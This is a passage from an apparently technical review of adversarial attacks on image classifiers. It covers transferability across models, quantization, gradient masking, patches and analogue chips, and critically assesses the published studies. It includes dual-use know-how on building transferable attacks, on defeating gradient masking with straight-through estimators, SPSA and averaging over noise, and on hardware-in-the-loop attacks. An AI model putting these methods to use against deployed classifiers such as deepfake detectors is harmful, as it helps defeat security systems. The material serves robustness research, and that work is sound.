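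An attack has a better chance of transferring if many different perturbations work. Tramèr and colleagues therefore counted how many successful perturbations they could find at right angles to one another. Each one has to point partly along the gradient, which limits the number. If every perturbation must raise the loss by at least a fraction α of what the same length straight along the gradient would achieve, there is room for at most

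1/α²

of them, as long as the loss is close to linear. An attacker whose budget is five times what the gradient direction requires needs only α = 1/5, which leaves room for 25.

On MNIST they found an average of about 44 such perturbations for one network, of which about 25 also fooled a second. Random mixtures of the perturbations fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The counts were lower for a pair of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They averaged about 15 and 2, though mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time. *PubDef* (2023) looked for a small shared set of directions on CIFAR-10, using 264 adversarial examples of each image built on many source models. It reports only some evidence of such a set, for attacks built on robustly trained models.

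Networks trained on similar data would pick up the same fragile patterns, which would explain why their boundaries are close. Szegedy's two halves of MNIST had no images in common, but they contained the same kinds of digits. Tramèr and colleagues proved a simple version of this idea. An attacker can compute the average input of each class and move an image along the difference between the averages, without using any model. Under certain assumptions about the data, this fools every linear classifier with a low error rate, and it can also fool more complex models.

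The data can also prevent transfer. Tramèr and colleagues made a variant of MNIST and tested linear models and quadratic ones, which also use products of pairs of inputs. Both kinds of model were vulnerable to adversarial examples, but the examples did not transfer between them.

### Interference between stored features

A more recent explanation concerns how networks represent features, the properties they recognise. Many features seem to correspond to directions in the space of a layer's outputs. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 ImageNet class scores from a layer of only 512 numbers, so at most 512 directions in that layer's space can be at right angles to each other. A network can represent more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

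The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all the other features i

The second term is an error caused by the overlap. If a layer with two numbers stores three features at 120 degrees to one another, each dot product is −0.5, so raising one feature by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. In ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the errors stay small. An attacker can change many features together so that the errors add up.

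*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small linear networks. Each input consisted of several blocks of numbers, one per class, and the correct answer was the class whose block had the largest sum. The network compressed the input into a hidden layer with fewer numbers than there were classes, then computed a score for each class. Because the input determines the correct answer, the researchers could discard any altered input whose true class had changed. With this compression, PGD found perturbations close to those the theory predicted. When the hidden layer had as many numbers as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

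In these networks, the most efficient way to raise the score of class k over that of class j is to change each input for class i in proportion to vᵢ·(vₖ − vⱼ). This depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them. Suppose a second network has the same arrangement but rotated, so that each vᵢ becomes Qvᵢ, where Q is a rotation or reflection and QᵀQ = I. Then

(Qvᵢ)·(Qvₖ − Qvⱼ) = vᵢᵀQᵀQ(vₖ − vⱼ) = vᵢ·(vₖ − vⱼ)

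The best attack is the same for both networks, even though all their internal numbers may differ.

Whether two networks learn the same arrangement depends on which features tend to occur together in the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds on three kinds of data and tested 45 pairs of networks for each kind.

| How features occurred in the training data | Arrangements learned from different seeds | Average transfer |
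|---|---|---|
| In a cyclic pattern linking all classes | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |
| In pairs | Partly similar | 33% |
| Independently | Varied widely | 5% |

These rates come from small constructed models, and the three kinds of data differed in more than the arrangement they produced. The evidence from real image classifiers is mixed. In transformer networks trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues compared each attack's effect on the other classes with the pattern expected from interference. The correlation was 0.89 when they limited the last layer to two numbers, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. In networks without a bottleneck, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes a network use fewer dimensions. They claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not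 that it is necessary.

If the account is right, moving fixed weights to another chip should hardly affect this source of transfer, because the feature directions change only through rounding. Retraining may rearrange them, and how similar they remain depends on the data.

### What do the models need to have in common?

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated the effects of design and data. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which are networks that judge whether a picture of a person is real or was made or altered by AI. The detectors covered every combination of six backbones (the main network design), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fake images. Pretraining means training a network on another task first, here recognising either objects or faces.

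For each of 60 detectors, researchers altered 2,000 fake images to fool it, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, then tested the altered images on the other 59. They used two attacks: a version of AutoAttack, and CW-EOT, which looks for perturbations that still work after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were built for. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.52%.

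Mamede and colleagues then compared pairs of detectors that shared a property with otherwise matched pairs that did not. The table gives the difference in attack success, in percentage points.

| Property shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Same set of fakes | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

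Shared design mattered most for whether AutoAttack transferred between detectors, while shared pretraining and data mattered most for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone may have similar decision boundaries close to an image, and that those with the same data may rely on the same fragile patterns, but they did not measure gradients or internal features. The effect of pretraining matters in practice because many developers start from a public pretrained network, which an attacker can also download.

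The detectors may have been less safe than the low averages suggest. For each image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any of a large group of surrogates produced a version that fooled the target. Even after they left out surrogates with the target's backbone or its complete set of fakes, the success rate was 64.48%. This is an upper bound, since it allows 60 or 80 attempts per image, depending on the target, and the attacker would need to learn which attempt had worked. Half of the remaining surrogates also shared the target's pretraining, the most important factor for CW-EOT. The researchers trained each detector only once, so they could not measure how much chance affected the results.

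### Do hand-designed features block transfer?

Some older image classifiers learn from features that people designed, rather than learning the features themselves from pixels. One method, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), divides a picture into cells and counts how often brightness changes in each of a few directions. Sorting the directions into a few bins might discard the small changes that fool a neural network.

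Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* with attacks built on VGG16. With a budget of 4/255, FGSM reduced the HOG classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. With the best HOG settings, a support vector machine's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 59.8%. The accuracy of AlexNet, an ordinary neural network, fell from 90% to 77% under the same attack.

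This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because Hsain and colleagues tested the classifiers on the same images they had trained them on. With the basic HOG settings, the support vector machine scored 74.3% on those images but only 33.4% on images held out from training. Much of its starting accuracy therefore came from memorising the images, and the attack may have worked partly by making them unfamiliar. Random noise of the same size might have had some of the same effect. The experiment also used a single surrogate and no repeated runs. It suggests that coarse hand-designed features do not reliably block transferred attacks, but not that every image classifier has the same weakness.

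FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 comparisons on the classical classifiers, and also on AlexNet. On VGG16, the surrogate model, PGD was much stronger, reducing accuracy to about 1%, compared with 18% for FGSM. Hsain and colleagues suspect that PGD's repeated steps exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. Tuning an attack on a downloaded model may therefore make it less effective against a product.

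### When does transfer fail?

Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues chose a target label for each of their 100 images and built examples that made one ImageNet network give that label. The other networks gave it for only 0% to 4% of the examples. A perturbation causes some error as soon as it leaves the region of correct answers, whose edges the networks largely share, but it causes the chosen error only if it ends up in one particular region out of a thousand. In the plane they examined, no network gave more than 21 different labels, so most target labels did not occur there.

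Attackers can improve their chances by using several surrogates. When Liu and colleagues built targeted examples on four of five networks together, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of them, depending on which network they left out. A perturbation that works on four networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. The perturbations were also larger, at about 30 brightness steps instead of 23.

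Attacks also transfer less well between networks of different designs, and the direction matters. Ravikumar and colleagues found that attacks transferred better from VGG networks to ResNets than the other way round. Some differences between directions may come from the size of the perturbations. When they trained ResNet-18 with two different optimisers (the rules for updating the weights), Carlini–Wagner examples transferred 88% of the time in one direction and 15% in the other, but the perturbations in the first direction were about four times as large. With PGD, which limited perturbations to the same size in both directions, the rates were 92% and 95%.

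Reducing the precision of the input can also keep an attack from transferring. Ravikumar and colleagues trained networks on images with only one or two bits per colour value, and few attacks from other networks transferred to them. Two bits allow four brightness levels, each covering 64 of the usual 256 steps. A change of 8 steps moves only about one value in eight to a neighbouring level, and rounding erases the rest. The changes that survive become eight times as large, so a linear score would on average shift about as far as before. Rounding therefore cannot fully explain the protection, and a network trained on such coarse images presumably also learns a different function. Still, one-bit inputs improved accuracy under attack by only about 9%. Rounding the weights or the activations had no consistent effect on transfer, which varied with the dataset and the network design.

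## Does lower numerical precision protect a network?

Quantization changes almost every weight in a network, and often every value that passes between its layers. This rounding usually does little to a strong attack, even one that relies on thousands of tiny changes adding up. It can stop a weak attack, and it can make the methods researchers use to find new attacks less reliable.

### Rounding errors mostly cancel

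Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, give a common rule for rounding a number x between 0 and 1 to n bits:

Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1) · x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

With 2 bits the only possible results are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, while 8 bits allow 256 results, 1/255 apart. Weights can be negative, so suppose a chip uses one of its n bits for the sign, divides the size of each weight by the largest size in the network, and applies the rule with the remaining n − 1 bits.

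The linear classifier from earlier sections has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1. At 8 bits the permitted weights are 0.1/127 apart, and at 4 bits 0.1/7 apart. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, they typically shift the score by

gap between permitted weights × √(number of inputs) / 6

The attack from before, which changes each input by 0.03, shifts it by much more.

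| Bits | Gap between permitted weights | Typical shift from rounding | Shift from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0008 | 0.004 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last column shows the effect of a perturbation built on the original weights and applied to the rounded ones. The perturbation keeps its full effect because rounding never reverses the sign of a weight. Rounding sets the smallest weights to zero but enlarges others, and the sum of the absolute weights stays at about 50.

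If every rounding error at 4 bits pushed the score in the same direction, the total would be about 1.8, more than the attack achieves. But the errors have no connection with the input, so they mostly cancel, like random noise, while the attacker's changes all add up. (An attacker who designs inputs around the rounding errors can sometimes fool only the compressed network.)

At 2 bits, rounding shifts scores by as much as their ordinary spread (0.53), so it would also change many answers on clean inputs. Developers who want very low precision therefore tend to train the network with rounding, which produces different weights.

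Deep networks are harder to analyse because they round at every layer, and later layers can shrink or enlarge the errors from earlier ones. Many also round the activations. With 4 bits, rounded activations between 0 and 1 are spaced 1/15 (about 0.067) apart. If an attack raises an activation by 0.02, rounding removes the increase about 70% of the time and turns it into an increase of 0.067 the other 30%. The average increase is still 0.02, so across many neurons the attack keeps most of its effect, though its effect on any one image becomes less predictable.

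### Gradient masking

Rounded activations also turn the network's output into a staircase, whose gradient is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. An attacker can try to estimate the slope instead, by running the network on two nearby inputs:

slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

The ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) attack estimates the slope of a function f for one input value at a time, by measuring f at x + h and x − h and dividing the difference by 2h. Suppose f only rounds x, a number between 0 and 1, to 8 bits, so that the underlying slope is 1, and the attacker uses h = 0.0001. About 95% of the time, both measurements round to the same value and the estimate is 0, which is not much use. Otherwise they round to adjacent values and the estimate is about 20, which is not much use either.

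Attackers can get around the problem in at least two ways. A straight-through estimator runs the network with rounding but computes the gradient as if each rounded value equalled the original. Developers already rely on this method to train low-precision networks, so attackers can use it too. SPSA, a method designed for noisy functions, gets a rough estimate of the gradient by changing all the inputs at once in random directions.

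Bernhard and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 networks they had trained at different precisions. The table gives the percentage of images each network still classified correctly under direct attack. BIM, the basic iterative method, is similar to PGD but has no random start.

| Attack | Full precision | 4-bit weights only | 4-bit weights and activations | 1-bit weights and activations |
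|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 0 | 0 | 73 | 56 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Carlini–Wagner, with a straight-through estimator | 3 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| BIM | 7 | 8 | 6 | 66 |

SPSA fooled the network with 4-bit weights and activations on every image, though the network looks fairly robust if tested only with ZOO. Rounding only the weights gave no apparent protection against any of the four attacks. This fits the staircase explanation, because the output still varies smoothly with the input when the weights are fixed and the activations are unrounded.

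The 1-bit network resisted BIM but not the Carlini–Wagner attack, so most of its apparent robustness was gradient masking. Still, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations had to be about a third larger than at full precision, and the network classified 16% of the images correctly even under SPSA. Extreme rounding may therefore make attacks somewhat harder, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 10 percentage points.

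*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* concludes more favourably that quantization offers some robustness, because attacks have trouble generating adversarial examples on quantized networks. This does hinder an attacker with poor tools. But if Bernhard's team had tried only ZOO, their 4-bit network would have supported the same conclusion.

### Do old attacks survive a change of precision?

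The evidence on whether attacks transfer between networks of different precision looks contradictory. Bernhard and colleagues found poor transfer. Only 31% of the FGSM examples that fooled their full-precision CIFAR-10 network also fooled all four fully quantized networks. They suggested that this happens because rounding can map a clean value and an attacked value to the same number, which cancels the attack, and because the gradients of networks with different precisions point in different directions.

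A third possible reason is that each network was trained separately, so the weights differed by much more than rounding would cause. Ravikumar's experiments with random seeds showed that retraining alone can make many attacks fail.

In *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks*, Shrestha and Großmann (2024) also trained a separate network for each precision. Their CIFAR-10 network was 89.1% accurate at full precision, 84.2% at 16 bits and 86.5% at 2 bits. Rounding to 16 bits is far too fine to lower accuracy by five percentage points, so the networks must have learned different functions. They found that quantization reduced transfer, but universal perturbations, single patterns that work on many images, still transferred comparatively well. Attacks that changed only a few selected pixels transferred poorly. On CIFAR-10 the universal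 patterns could change a pixel by up to 0.1, twice as much as FGSM could, which may partly explain their success.

To isolate the effect of precision, researchers have to train a network once and then round its values. Costa and Pinto did this in *David and Goliath* (2024) with three small networks for microcontrollers, the cheap processors in household devices and sensors. One classified CIFAR-10 images, one detected people and one recognised coffee plant diseases. They altered images to fool the full-precision versions, rounded those images and tested them on the 16-bit and 8-bit versions.

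The next table shows the results for CIFAR-10. The average change is measured in brightness steps of 1/255 and calculated from the total change that Costa and Pinto report. DeepFool, the Boundary attack and GeoDA all look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

| Attack on the full-precision network | Average change per colour value | Accuracy at full precision | Accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at 8 bits |
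|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, keeping the overall change small | 0.2 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, keeping the largest change small | 1.1 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Boundary | 0.7 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 3.1 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |

Rounding seems to protect an 8-bit network from small perturbations but not from larger ones. If the 8-bit input grid matches the brightness steps of the image, rounding erases any change smaller than half a step. That would remove most of a DeepFool perturbation, whose changes average about a quarter of a step, but AutoAttack's typical change of 0.8 of a step would round up to a full step. PGD showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the 8-bit network's accuracy fell in jumps as the perturbation grew, while the 16-bit network matched the full-precision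 one throughout.

Rounding away the attack's changes cannot explain the failures at 16 bits, where the grid is 256 times finer than at 8 bits. GeoDA's changes were large enough to survive rounding at either precision, yet most of its examples failed on both rounded networks. Such attacks stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary can undo them. The same can happen when an attack is transferred to another model.

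Costa and Pinto also blame misaligned gradients, but their measurements do not fit this explanation well. On CIFAR-10, they found no alignment between the gradients of the full-precision and 16-bit networks, although PGD worked equally well on both. On the coffee images, the gradients were almost perfectly aligned, yet the 8-bit network correctly classified 40.6% of the DeepFool examples, compared with 2.3% for the full-precision network.

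In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) report that attacks on CIFAR-10 transferred equally well to 8-bit and full-precision networks. (TinyML is machine learning on very small, low-power devices.) The attacks could change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps, too much for 8-bit rounding to erase. The researchers also built the perturbations on a separate surrogate network, so only those that transferred between models could work on either target. This is compatible with the failures of DeepFool and GeoDA, which made changes that only just worked on one particular network.

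### A hardware weakness or a hidden one?

Huckelberry and colleagues conclude instead that their experiment exposed a weakness specific to quantized hardware. They collected the target's labels for 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a full-precision surrogate, already pretrained on ImageNet, on those labeled images, and ran FGSM or PGD on the surrogate.

The surrogates agreed with the target on about 83% of images, whether the target used 8 bits or full precision. The table below compares the fall in CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percentage points, under this attack and five direct attacks. Huckelberry and colleagues took the figures for the direct attacks from Costa and Pinto and did not repeat the measurements.

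| Attack | 8-bit network | Full-precision network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on a surrogate | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| FGSM on a surrogate | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| ZOO | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square, limiting the largest change | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Square, limiting the overall change | 19.7 | 41.0 |
| Boundary | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| GeoDA | 74.5 | 77.3 |

With PGD, the surrogate attack did almost the same damage to the 8-bit network as to the full-precision one. If it exploited a weakness that only quantized hardware has, it should have done much less damage at full precision. The argument for such a weakness is that the attack beats ZOO and both versions of Square on the 8-bit network, but at full precision it loses to ZOO and to the version of Square that limits the largest change. This ranking changed because ZOO and Square did less damage at 8 bits.

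A better explanation for the whole table is that both networks share a weakness, which quantization hides from some direct attacks. ZOO needs to estimate a gradient from small changes in the network's output. Square tries random square-shaped changes to the input and keeps those that help. Both get little guidance when the output does not change. The Boundary attack and GeoDA use only the final label, and they succeeded at both precisions.

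Costa and Pinto had already run an experiment that distinguishes between the two readings. When they ran ZOO directly on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy stayed at 87.5% and the attack changed no pixels. When they ran ZOO on the full-precision network and transferred the images, the 8-bit network's accuracy fell to 39.6%. The version of the Square attack that limits the largest change to any pixel value left accuracy at 82.3% when run directly and 29.9% when transferred. The 8-bit network was vulnerable to these perturbations, but the attacks could not find them by querying it.

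ZOO's complete failure may be due to rounding. An ordinary image already consists of whole brightness steps, so if the network rounds its input to the same steps, a tiny test change disappears before the first layer and every estimated slope is zero. When Costa and Pinto checked gradients on CIFAR-10, they found that 88% of the estimated entries were zero at 8 bits, compared with 70% at full precision.

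Costa and Pinto nevertheless argue that quantization gives some real protection by moving images further from the decision boundary. Their main evidence is that the Boundary attack, run directly, needed a change about seven times as large at 8 bits (1.38 instead of 0.19, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes). But this is only the smallest change the attack found, and a smaller one may exist. AutoAttack's transferred examples had an average size of 0.17 and reduced the 8-bit network to 9.8% accuracy. Even if rounding the images made these changes somewhat larger, most images must have had a misclassified version within a distance of about 0.2. The Boundary attack apparently searches the 8-bit network inefficiently.

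The person detector results also show that one attack is not enough to judge robustness. Huckelberry and colleagues reduced the detector's accuracy by only 10 to 13 points, but in Costa and Pinto's tests, AutoAttack examples transferred from the full-precision detector reduced the 8-bit version to 2.2% accuracy. The smaller drop is more likely due to poor surrogates, which were 70% to 72% accurate on this task, compared with about 86% for the target. Huckelberry and colleagues instead suggest that a classifier with two answers has a simpler boundary that is harder to cross.

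Huckelberry's attack still matters in practice. An attacker who can feed digital images directly into a device and see its output needs about half an hour to collect the labels on the fastest of three boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest. The team estimates that the Square attack would take 9 to 136 hours on the same boards, depending on the version.

It is less clear which of these results come from physical devices. Costa and Pinto ran their experiments on two identical microcontroller boards, the STM NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q. Huckelberry and colleagues describe equipment for sending altered images to a chip, but they name their three boards only when discussing timing, and they calculated the total times from the average over 1,000 queries. Bernhard's and Shrestha's networks used low-precision arithmetic simulated during training. Simulation is less of a limitation for digital chips, because integer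 sums give the same result in any order. A simulator that follows the chip's rounding rules exactly should therefore produce the same outputs as the chip, including the same errors.

### Patches that people can see

If quantization stops small perturbations mainly by erasing them, large visible changes should survive it better. An adversarial patch is a small area of an image that the attacker may fill with any pattern, for example with a printed sticker. A patch of 6 by 6 pixels covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image.

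*Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024) tested patches built on full-precision networks against quantized ones. *TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026), a later paper on a defence, added results for a second type of patch. The two types, LAVAN and GAP, come from different design methods. The table gives attack success rates on networks trained for low precision.

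| Patch | Network and images | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAN | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| GAP | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 56.7% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| GAP | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 59.7% | 48.7% | 40.7% |
| LAVAN | Inception-v3, ImageNet | 89.1% | 60.1% | 55.3% | 50.7% |

LAVAN patches on CIFAR-10 lost little effectiveness at lower precision, even at 2 bits. Shifting the patch by 18 pixels in each direction or rotating it by 30 degrees still left the success rate on the 2-bit network at about 70%. A 12-by-12-pixel patch succeeded 84.9% of the time at 2 bits, but it covers 14% of the image and may cause some errors simply by hiding the object.

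The other rows do not support the claim that patches are nearly immune to quantization. Patches in those rows lost roughly 30 points or more by 8 bits, where rounding errors should be small. Training for low precision changes the weights, which could explain part of the drop. It cannot explain all of it, because the figure for Swin-S, an ImageNet network that the researchers only rounded after training, fell similarly, from 91.8% to 62.1%. On current evidence, how well a patch survives depends on the patch and the network, as with smaller perturbations.

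All these rates are for patches built at 32 bits, so they measure how well an existing attack persists at lower precision. An attacker with access to the 2-bit VGG-19 network could build a new patch for it and might regain much of the lost success rate, so the 41% success rate does not mean that the network resists patches 59% of the time.

One possible reason that patches transfer as well as they do is that they strongly activate a network's early layers. Guesmi and colleagues found this activity at the patch's location at every precision they examined, as one would expect from a large, high-contrast pattern. In 2026 they proposed a second explanation, based on gradients. The gradients of an ImageNet network at different precisions pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05 between full precision and the others (1 means the same direction and 0 means a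 right angle). But when the researchers summarised each gradient map with HOG, which counts edge directions, the similarity rose to about 0.8. They concluded that the maps share a structure that helps patches transfer.

That figure is less impressive than it looks because HOG produces counts, and two lists of non-negative numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity even if they are unrelated. For two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. The similarity also barely changed with precision, so it cannot explain why patches work less well at 2 bits than at 8.

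The defence, TriQDef, trains one set of weights to work at several precisions. It penalises the network when its versions at different precisions produce similar internal features or similar gradient maps for an image with a patch, and it adds the lower precisions gradually to keep training stable. Guesmi and colleagues report that it reduces attack success by more than 40% for combinations of patch and precision not seen in training, and lowers clean accuracy by about 2%. The penalties make the versions differ from one another, which should stop an attacker from reusing a patch built at another precision. They seem less likely to protect against a patch built for the exact version in the product.

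### Pruning

Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them, but the linear classifier suggests a similar result. If an engineer sets the smaller half of its 1,000 weights to zero, the absolute values of the rest add up to 37.5 instead of 50, so the attack shifts the score by 1.1 instead of 1.5. The standard deviation of ordinary scores also falls slightly, to 0.49. The attacker can still change the answer for about 98% of inputs, compared with more than 99% before, because the small weights contributed little to the shift or the standard deviation.

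*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) tested adversarial examples built on ResNet50 against networks of other designs, both before and after pruning. The pruned networks were about as vulnerable as the originals, and examples built on other networks produced similar results.

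## Are analogue and spiking chips less vulnerable?

Analogue and spiking chips are less common than digital chips and depart further from the arithmetic used in training. A digital chip makes the same rounding errors every time, whereas an analogue chip computes with electric currents, which vary slightly from one run to the next. Spiking chips compute with brief pulses over time. In the most thorough analogue experiment, attacks succeeded less often than on digital hardware, but the attackers did not use the standard method for dealing with noise. Spiking networks are vulnerable to attacks designed for them, including on physical chips.

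### How an analogue chip multiplies

An ordinary processor has to move weights from memory to its arithmetic circuits, which costs time and energy. An analogue in-memory chip multiplies where the weights already are. It contains grids of wires called crossbars. Where a row crosses a column, a small device holds one weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. Each device then passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, write the current from column j as

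Iⱼ = Σ Vᵢ · Gᵢⱼ

where Vᵢ is the voltage on row i and Gᵢⱼ is the conductance at the crossing. This is the weighted sum that a neuron needs. If two rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts through devices of 50 and 100 microsiemens, each device passes 10 microamperes and the column delivers 20. Conductances cannot be negative, so the chip holds the positive and negative parts of a weight in separate devices and subtracts one current from the other.

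The result is only approximate. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, describe several sources of error in an IBM research chip that uses phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline:

- Programming noise is the gap between the conductance that the engineer wanted and the one the device received. It arises once, when the chip is loaded.
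- Read noise is a random fluctuation in the conductance each time the chip uses it.
- Output noise comes mainly from the amplifiers and other circuits that process the column currents.
- Drift is a slow change in conductance. In a simulation of the chip, a network's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week.

In the notation f(x; θ, h), programming noise acts like a fixed error in θ that differs from chip to chip, so two chips loaded with the same weights compute slightly different functions. Read noise and output noise make h random, so the same image can receive different scores on two runs. The limit δ on how far a platform moves the scores then holds only with some probability. A wrong answer will recur on almost every run if its score has a large lead, but only on some runs if the lead is small.

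### IBM's test on a physical chip

Lammie's team at IBM tested a small image network on CIFAR-10. They first retrained it to tolerate the chip's errors by adding random noise to its weights, with the amount of noise based on measurements of the hardware. They then compared five targets.

| Target | Weights | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, in software | Ordinary training, 32 bits | 88.42% |
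| Retrained network, in software | Retrained with noise, 32 bits | 87.80% |
| Simulated digital chip | Retrained, then rounded to 4 bits | 86.56% |
| Simulated analogue chip | Retrained, with simulated noise | 84.85% |
| Physical analogue chip | Retrained, stored as conductances | 84.31% |

The researchers used three attacks: PGD, the Square attack and OnePixel, which changes very few pixels. The last two do not use gradients. For each attack, they increased the number of steps and the size of the change together, stopping while the altered images still showed the original object. They counted only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack, so that a less accurate target would not look more vulnerable because it made more mistakes. This measure hardly depended on accuracy. As a network's accuracy rose from 64% to 88% during training, the success rate of one PGD attack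 stayed between 85% and 86%.

All three attacks succeeded least often on the physical chip and slightly more often on the simulated chip. Success rates were higher on the digital chip, higher still on the retrained network and highest on the original network. *Nature Communications* published the study in February 2025.

Some of this advantage would remain without the chip. The retrained network was harder to attack than the original even when both ran in software at full precision, so the training itself had improved θ. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a similar benefit for another family of analogue devices, even when the engineers had limited knowledge of which faults would occur. A fair estimate of the hardware's contribution therefore uses the retrained network as its baseline, not the original.

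The comparison also favoured the physical chip because the team built the attacks on it using its simulation, whereas they built the attacks on the first four targets directly. The chip's low figure therefore measures how well attacks transfer from the simulation to the hardware, and an attacker with access to the chip might do better.

To find out, the team ran what they call hardware-in-the-loop attacks. For PGD, the procedure was as follows:

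1. Send 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and record the outputs.
2. Find the weights that best explain those outputs, since the chip's real weights differ from the intended ones.
3. Run an image on the chip and record the inputs to every layer and the final scores.
4. Calculate the gradient in software, using the estimated weights and the recorded values.
5. Alter the image and repeat from step 3.

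They ran PGD and OnePixel this way on 1,000 images. The resulting examples worked better on the physical chip than those built on the simulation, but not as well as attacks built and tested on the simulated digital chip. The weakness therefore persists on the analogue chip, and the earlier figures had understated it. The chip still kept some advantage, even against an attacker who could measure its internal signals.

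Few attackers could do this to a finished product. They would need to probe voltages inside the chip or infer them from a side channel, and drift would slowly make the estimated weights out of date. An attack that works on one chip would probably still work on another of the same design. Lammie and colleagues argue that each example suits one particular chip, so an attacker could not use it on many devices. But in their own results, attacks built on the simulation worked about as well on the physical chip as on the simulation itself, even though the simulation did not copy that chip's particular programming errors.

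### Which noise mattered?

In simulation, the team switched on one source of noise at a time. They placed the noise on either the weights or the output currents, and either drew it once and kept it fixed or redrew it repeatedly. They adjusted the noise level so that each version lost the same accuracy on clean images, about 5%, and then attacked each version with PGD.

Output noise gave more protection than weight noise. Lammie and colleagues suggest that this is because the size of the error from weight noise depends on the input, while the size of output noise does not. The physical chip, which has both kinds, fell between the two. Weight noise alone matched the chip's robustness only when it was strong enough to lower accuracy by about 5%. Weight noise that lowered accuracy by 1% or 2.5% still helped, but much less.

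Fixed noise protected the network as well as noise that kept changing, which is surprising if the chip's protection comes from unpredictability. An error that never changes after programming is equivalent to a slightly different set of weights, and an attacker who measures those weights can use them to compute an attack. Fixed noise may therefore protect the network largely because the attacker studied a slightly different network from the one that produced the answer. This kind of mismatch also makes some attacks fail to transfer between separately trained models.

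The team also simulated larger networks that would not fit on the chip, which holds about 4.2 million weights. One was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. Another recognised 10,000 species of plants and animals. The simulated analogue chip was again the hardest to attack for both networks. These results depend on the simulation, though it matched the physical chip on CIFAR-10.

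Engineers are trying to reduce all of this noise because it lowers accuracy, and Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as the noise does. A manufacturer could keep the protection by adding noise on purpose, with a small loss of accuracy. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the noise protects against an attacker who prepares for it.

### Can an attacker average out the noise?

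The standard objection to noise as a defence is that it may only mask the gradient. If a network's gradient differs on each run, PGD takes steps in partly random directions. Noise can also make score-based attacks such as Square less effective, because it can make a useless change look helpful.

An attacker can respond by averaging. In expectation over transformation, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over everything random in the system. With h now standing for one random state of the hardware, the aim is to find the δ within the budget that maximises

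E[L(f(x + δ; θ, h), y)]

where L is the loss for the correct label y and E is the average over h. The attacker cannot calculate this average exactly, but can run the network m times and average the gradients:

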